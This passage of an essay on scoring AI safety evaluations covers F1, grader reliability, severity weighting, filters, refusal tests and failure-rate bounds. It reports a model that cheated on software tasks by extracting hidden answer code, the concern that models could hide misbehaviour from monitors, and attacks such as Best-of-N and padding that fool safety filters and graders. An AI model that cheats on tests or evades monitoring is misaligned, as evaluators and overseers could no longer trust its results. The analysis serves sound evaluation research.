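Raw agreement can hide the problem. Command-A, another of the judges, gave an advice reply and its translations the same safety verdict 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. It gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance.

A grader's scores can also depend on the language of the policy. In the Mozilla.ai tests, a grader called Glider scored 60 replies from each of three models against a safety policy in English and again against the same policy in Farsi. The two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of each model's 60 replies. An F1 computed from Glider's labels would therefore depend partly on the language of the policy.

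### Unequal harms and an artificial mix

F1 gives a rude reply the same weight as instructions for making a weapon. Most safety benchmarks also ignore differences in severity, whether or not they use F1. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

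The mix of requests in a test seldom matches the mix in real use, and this mismatch changes precision and F1, as it does for a hallucination detector. Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. They multiply the share of test requests it failed to refuse by the share of requests of that kind in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column applies their formula to a million queries.

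| Category | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(For the last two rows, the paper prints values equivalent to 11,500 and 1,200, which don't follow from its formula.) The refusal rates all lie between 80 and 98%, but the number of unrefused requests differs by a factor of about 800. These numbers still don't measure harm, because real requests may be milder than those in the test, and 11 bad replies about self-harm could matter more than 9,000 sexual ones.

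The mix is most misleading when a test contains only harmful requests. Take "should be refused" as the positive class and give System C, which refuses everything, 500 harmful requests. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. No refusal can be a false positive because every request should be refused, so if r is the share a system refuses, its F1 is

F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

Without harmless requests in the test set, F1 rises whenever the system refuses more, so it adds no information beyond the refusal rate. Adding 500 harmless requests would lower System C's F1 to 0.67, and its score on the combined metric used in OffTopicEval would be 0. Goh and colleagues use the share of safe responses to adversarial prompts as their safety score, and warn that it does not measure whether the chatbot is useful.

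### Inputs and behaviour that defeat the test

Unlike claimants who ask about deadlines, attackers are trying to make the assistant fail. They write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and keep the ones that work. The resulting failure rate depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the model, so it can't serve as an estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure.

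Some attacks also select for mistakes by the grader. Best-of-N, for example, makes up to 10,000 attempts with random changes to the characters in the prompt, then keeps the output that the grader scores as most harmful. The more attempts it makes, the more likely it is to find a harmless output that the grader wrongly flags. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after a correction for the grader's precision.

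The model under test can defeat the measurement too. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR summarises such tests as a time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

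| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR considers none of the figures robust, and regards 270 hours as well beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Computing an F1 score instead of a time horizon would require the same decision, because each cheated task would have to be counted as a true positive, counted as an error or excluded. Excluding the cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most and gave by far the widest interval, even though it seems the most neutral option.

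METR also found it partly reassuring that the model cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less visibly, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected failures could therefore mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. The benefits office doesn't have this problem with wrong deadlines, because they stay in the transcript, where anyone can compare them with the handbook.

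### Parts of safety evaluation where F1 works

F1 is still usable for some safety tasks. When evaluators fix the items and the labels for part of the problem, F1 works about as well there as it does for documents.

The clearest case is safety filters, which are detectors that label prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four filters from 2024 on 100 model responses, half of which people had labelled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories and, in a separate test, added harmless text before and after each response. Neither change made the harmful responses harmless. The F1 column is for the original responses, and the other columns are percentages.

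| Filter | F1 | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Missed as stories | Missed with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.93 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.92 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.63 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

F1 is useful in the second column, where it separates two good filters from two weaker ones and shows that ShieldGemma scores below the 0.67 a filter would get by flagging everything. But WildGuard, the best filter on the original responses, missed every harmful response once someone had added text, so its F1 fell from 0.93 to 0. An operator who expects attacks needs a separate score for them.

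The test was also small. WildGuard missed one of 50 harmful responses, so its true miss rate could be about 10%. And if only 1% of the responses were harmful, the error rates measured in this test would give it an F1 of 0.14. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in this test, so its actual F1 could well be higher.

Paired tests penalize a system that refuses everything. XSTest's 450 prompts include harmless requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests that resemble them. An invented pair in this style is "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn?" and "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" A system that refuses both is wrong on the first, and one that answers both is wrong on the second, so precision and recall for refusals are both informative.

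However, XSTest has become too easy for current models. AIMS's *XSTest*, a Stanford web page with the responses of 81 models, marks the test as saturated. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found average pass rates between 92 and 94% on the harmful prompts in XSTest and two other sets of harmful prompts. The models on the AIMS page also received the prompts without an operator's instructions, so the results don't show how a benefits assistant with a long list of rules would respond.

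Safety knowledge is the third part of safety evaluation that evaluators can test with closed-ended questions. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 short questions about subjects such as Chinese law, health and discrimination. Each has a single answer that should not change, and none asks for anything harmful. The paper uses SimpleQA's F-score to grade the answers. Of the 38 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, o1-preview scored highest with 73.1, followed by Qwen-Max with 63.5 and Doubao-pro-32k with 63.1.

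The F-score adds little here because the models hardly ever refused. o1-preview answered 72.9% of all questions correctly, almost the same as its F-score. The scores by subject are less reliable than the total. For example, only about 32 questions concern insults and hate, so one more correct answer would raise a model's accuracy on that subject by three points. More importantly, the scores do not measure behaviour. A model can know that a practice is illegal and still help with it. Tan and colleagues report that models with higher scores usually gave safer responses to risky requests, but they checked this on only seven models.

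Even with a fixed list of prompts and labels, a total score may combine several different traits. HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests, is still hard enough to separate models, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which prompts each of 81 models passed. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with a single hidden trait had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

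Two systems could therefore have the same total score but behave quite differently. About a quarter of HarmBench's requests are for copyrighted text. A system that reproduced all of that text but refused 90% of the other requests would score about 67%, as would one that refused every copyright request but only 56% of the others. Data from 81 models, many from the same few developers, are not enough to determine how many traits there are, but they are good evidence that there is more than one.

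### Zero failures in 3,000 trials

When "harmful output" is the positive class, F1 is of no use if a test finds no failures, because there are no true positives. This result is common, since the failures that matter most are often rare.

Suppose the benefits office runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no harmful reply. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.001 it is about 0.05. A system that fails once in 1,000 conversations would therefore pass this test one time in 20, so the office can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is at most 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is

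1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter two-sided version with 0.025 in place of 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.12%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million conversations a day would still produce about 1,000 harmful replies daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure.

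The trials also have to be independent. If the office sends 100 prompts 30 times each, the 3,000 replies count as only about 100 trials for failures that depend mainly on the prompt, so the upper limit is about 3%. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful replies, the upper limit after 3,000 independent trials with no flags is 0.125%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of conversation in the test, not to jailbreaks, other languages or a tool that the assistant gets next month. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that such shifts, whether or not an attacker causes them, can make rare failures much more common. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intention to attack, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

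Angell and colleagues also measure rare failures with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful text more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely as it would be under the original. The estimated rate of harmful responses for the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 responses to see one such failure, whereas Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of this size from 500.

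Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful responses to one prompt and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the grader judges each response correctly, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. Both methods require access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack. They also produce a probability for a given prompt but don't measure how often users will send it.

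Most published evaluations use much simpler statistics or none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks of all kinds. Only 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What evaluators report instead

Evaluators who can't justify a single score usually break the results down. Goh and colleagues tested two government chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more that inserted those prompts into attack templates. They recommend reporting results by type of risk and by severity, and having people read the failures before deciding whether they are tolerable. They don't set a general pass mark, because acceptable risk depends on the use.

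An invented test of two versions of the benefits assistant, with 300 conversations per scenario, shows why this is better than a total:

| Scenario | Severity | Failures, version 1 | Failures, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angry claimant gets a rude reply | Low | 24 | 12 |
| A claimant mentions suicide and gets no help | High | 3 | 6 |
| The assistant reveals another person's records | High | 0 | 0 |
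| All 900 conversations | | 27 (3%) | 18 (2%) |

Version 2 has the better total, but the results by scenario show that it is more polite and may be worse at handling people in danger. The rise from three failures to six could be chance, but a specialist can read all nine conversations in an afternoon and see whether the failures have a common cause. The true failure rate in the third row could still be about 1%, even though no failures were observed.

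Yu and colleagues go further and assign numbers to severity. In a trial evaluation of chatbots' replies to American teenagers about mental health, they took four severity levels from a clinical assessment scale and, with experts' advice, weighted them 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They multiplied these weights by how far each reply fell short of good practice and by the estimated number of such conversations.

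In conversations about suicide attempts that had caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave below-standard replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more users. The average burden per conversation, calculated from the published totals, was higher for Claude Sonnet 5, at about 0.52 compared with 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A health ministry would want the total burden, while a school choosing a chatbot would want the burden per conversation.

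Yu and colleagues present these rough numbers as an illustration. The number of users, the share of conversations about each problem and the severity weights are all estimates. A language model graded the replies, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled judgements. The severity weights are as subjective as the penalty L for a wrong answer, but a psychiatrist can dispute a specific value, such as the 0.4.
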